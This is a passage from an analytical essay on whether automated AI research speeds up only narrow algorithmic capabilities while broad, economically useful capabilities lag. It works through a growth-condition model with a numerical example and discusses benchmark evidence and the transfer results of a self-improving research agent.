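An improvement can reach the next system and still do little for most users. Lambert objects that automatable research is too narrow. Cunningham and colleagues draw a related distinction in their model between *narrow* capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the core feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities lagged behind.

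For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they have to keep responding to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the growth condition for how this response changes as efficiency rises:

E + (percentage change in the response for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency) > 1

Suppose E is 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. At first, a 1 per cent rise in efficiency improves broad capabilities by 0.5 per cent, but this response shrinks by 0.2 per cent with every 1 per cent rise in efficiency. Adding E and −0.2 gives 0.9, and because this is below 1, growth in broad capabilities slows. After ten doublings of efficiency, algorithms would be improving twice as fast in percentage terms as at the start, but broad capabilities would be improving half as fast.

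This could happen if existing methods were enough to make AI superhuman at optimising algorithms, while other work needed data that was hard to get. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

Past results are some evidence against a widening gap. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in training compute, so Cunningham and colleagues guess that the extra term is close to zero for capability measured by the index. But the index combines benchmarks, which favour problems that are easy to score, so it could miss a growing gap between benchmark scores and usefulness in less well-defined work.

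The main reply is that an agent trying only to raise a score might still discover a method with much wider uses, such as one that lets models keep learning while people use them. Experiments in which models edit their own weights are a small step in that direction, though the gains so far have been on test problems.

AIDE² provides limited support for this reply. Some of its largest gains were on the weather benchmark, even though its developers had selected agents for how well they did on machine learning, algorithms and agent software. But the weather benchmark also had a clear numerical score, so the result shows transfer to a new subject, not to research without a score. To test that harder kind of transfer, researchers could give the first and last versions of such an agent the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues used, and have the same experts grade the papers both versions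 write.
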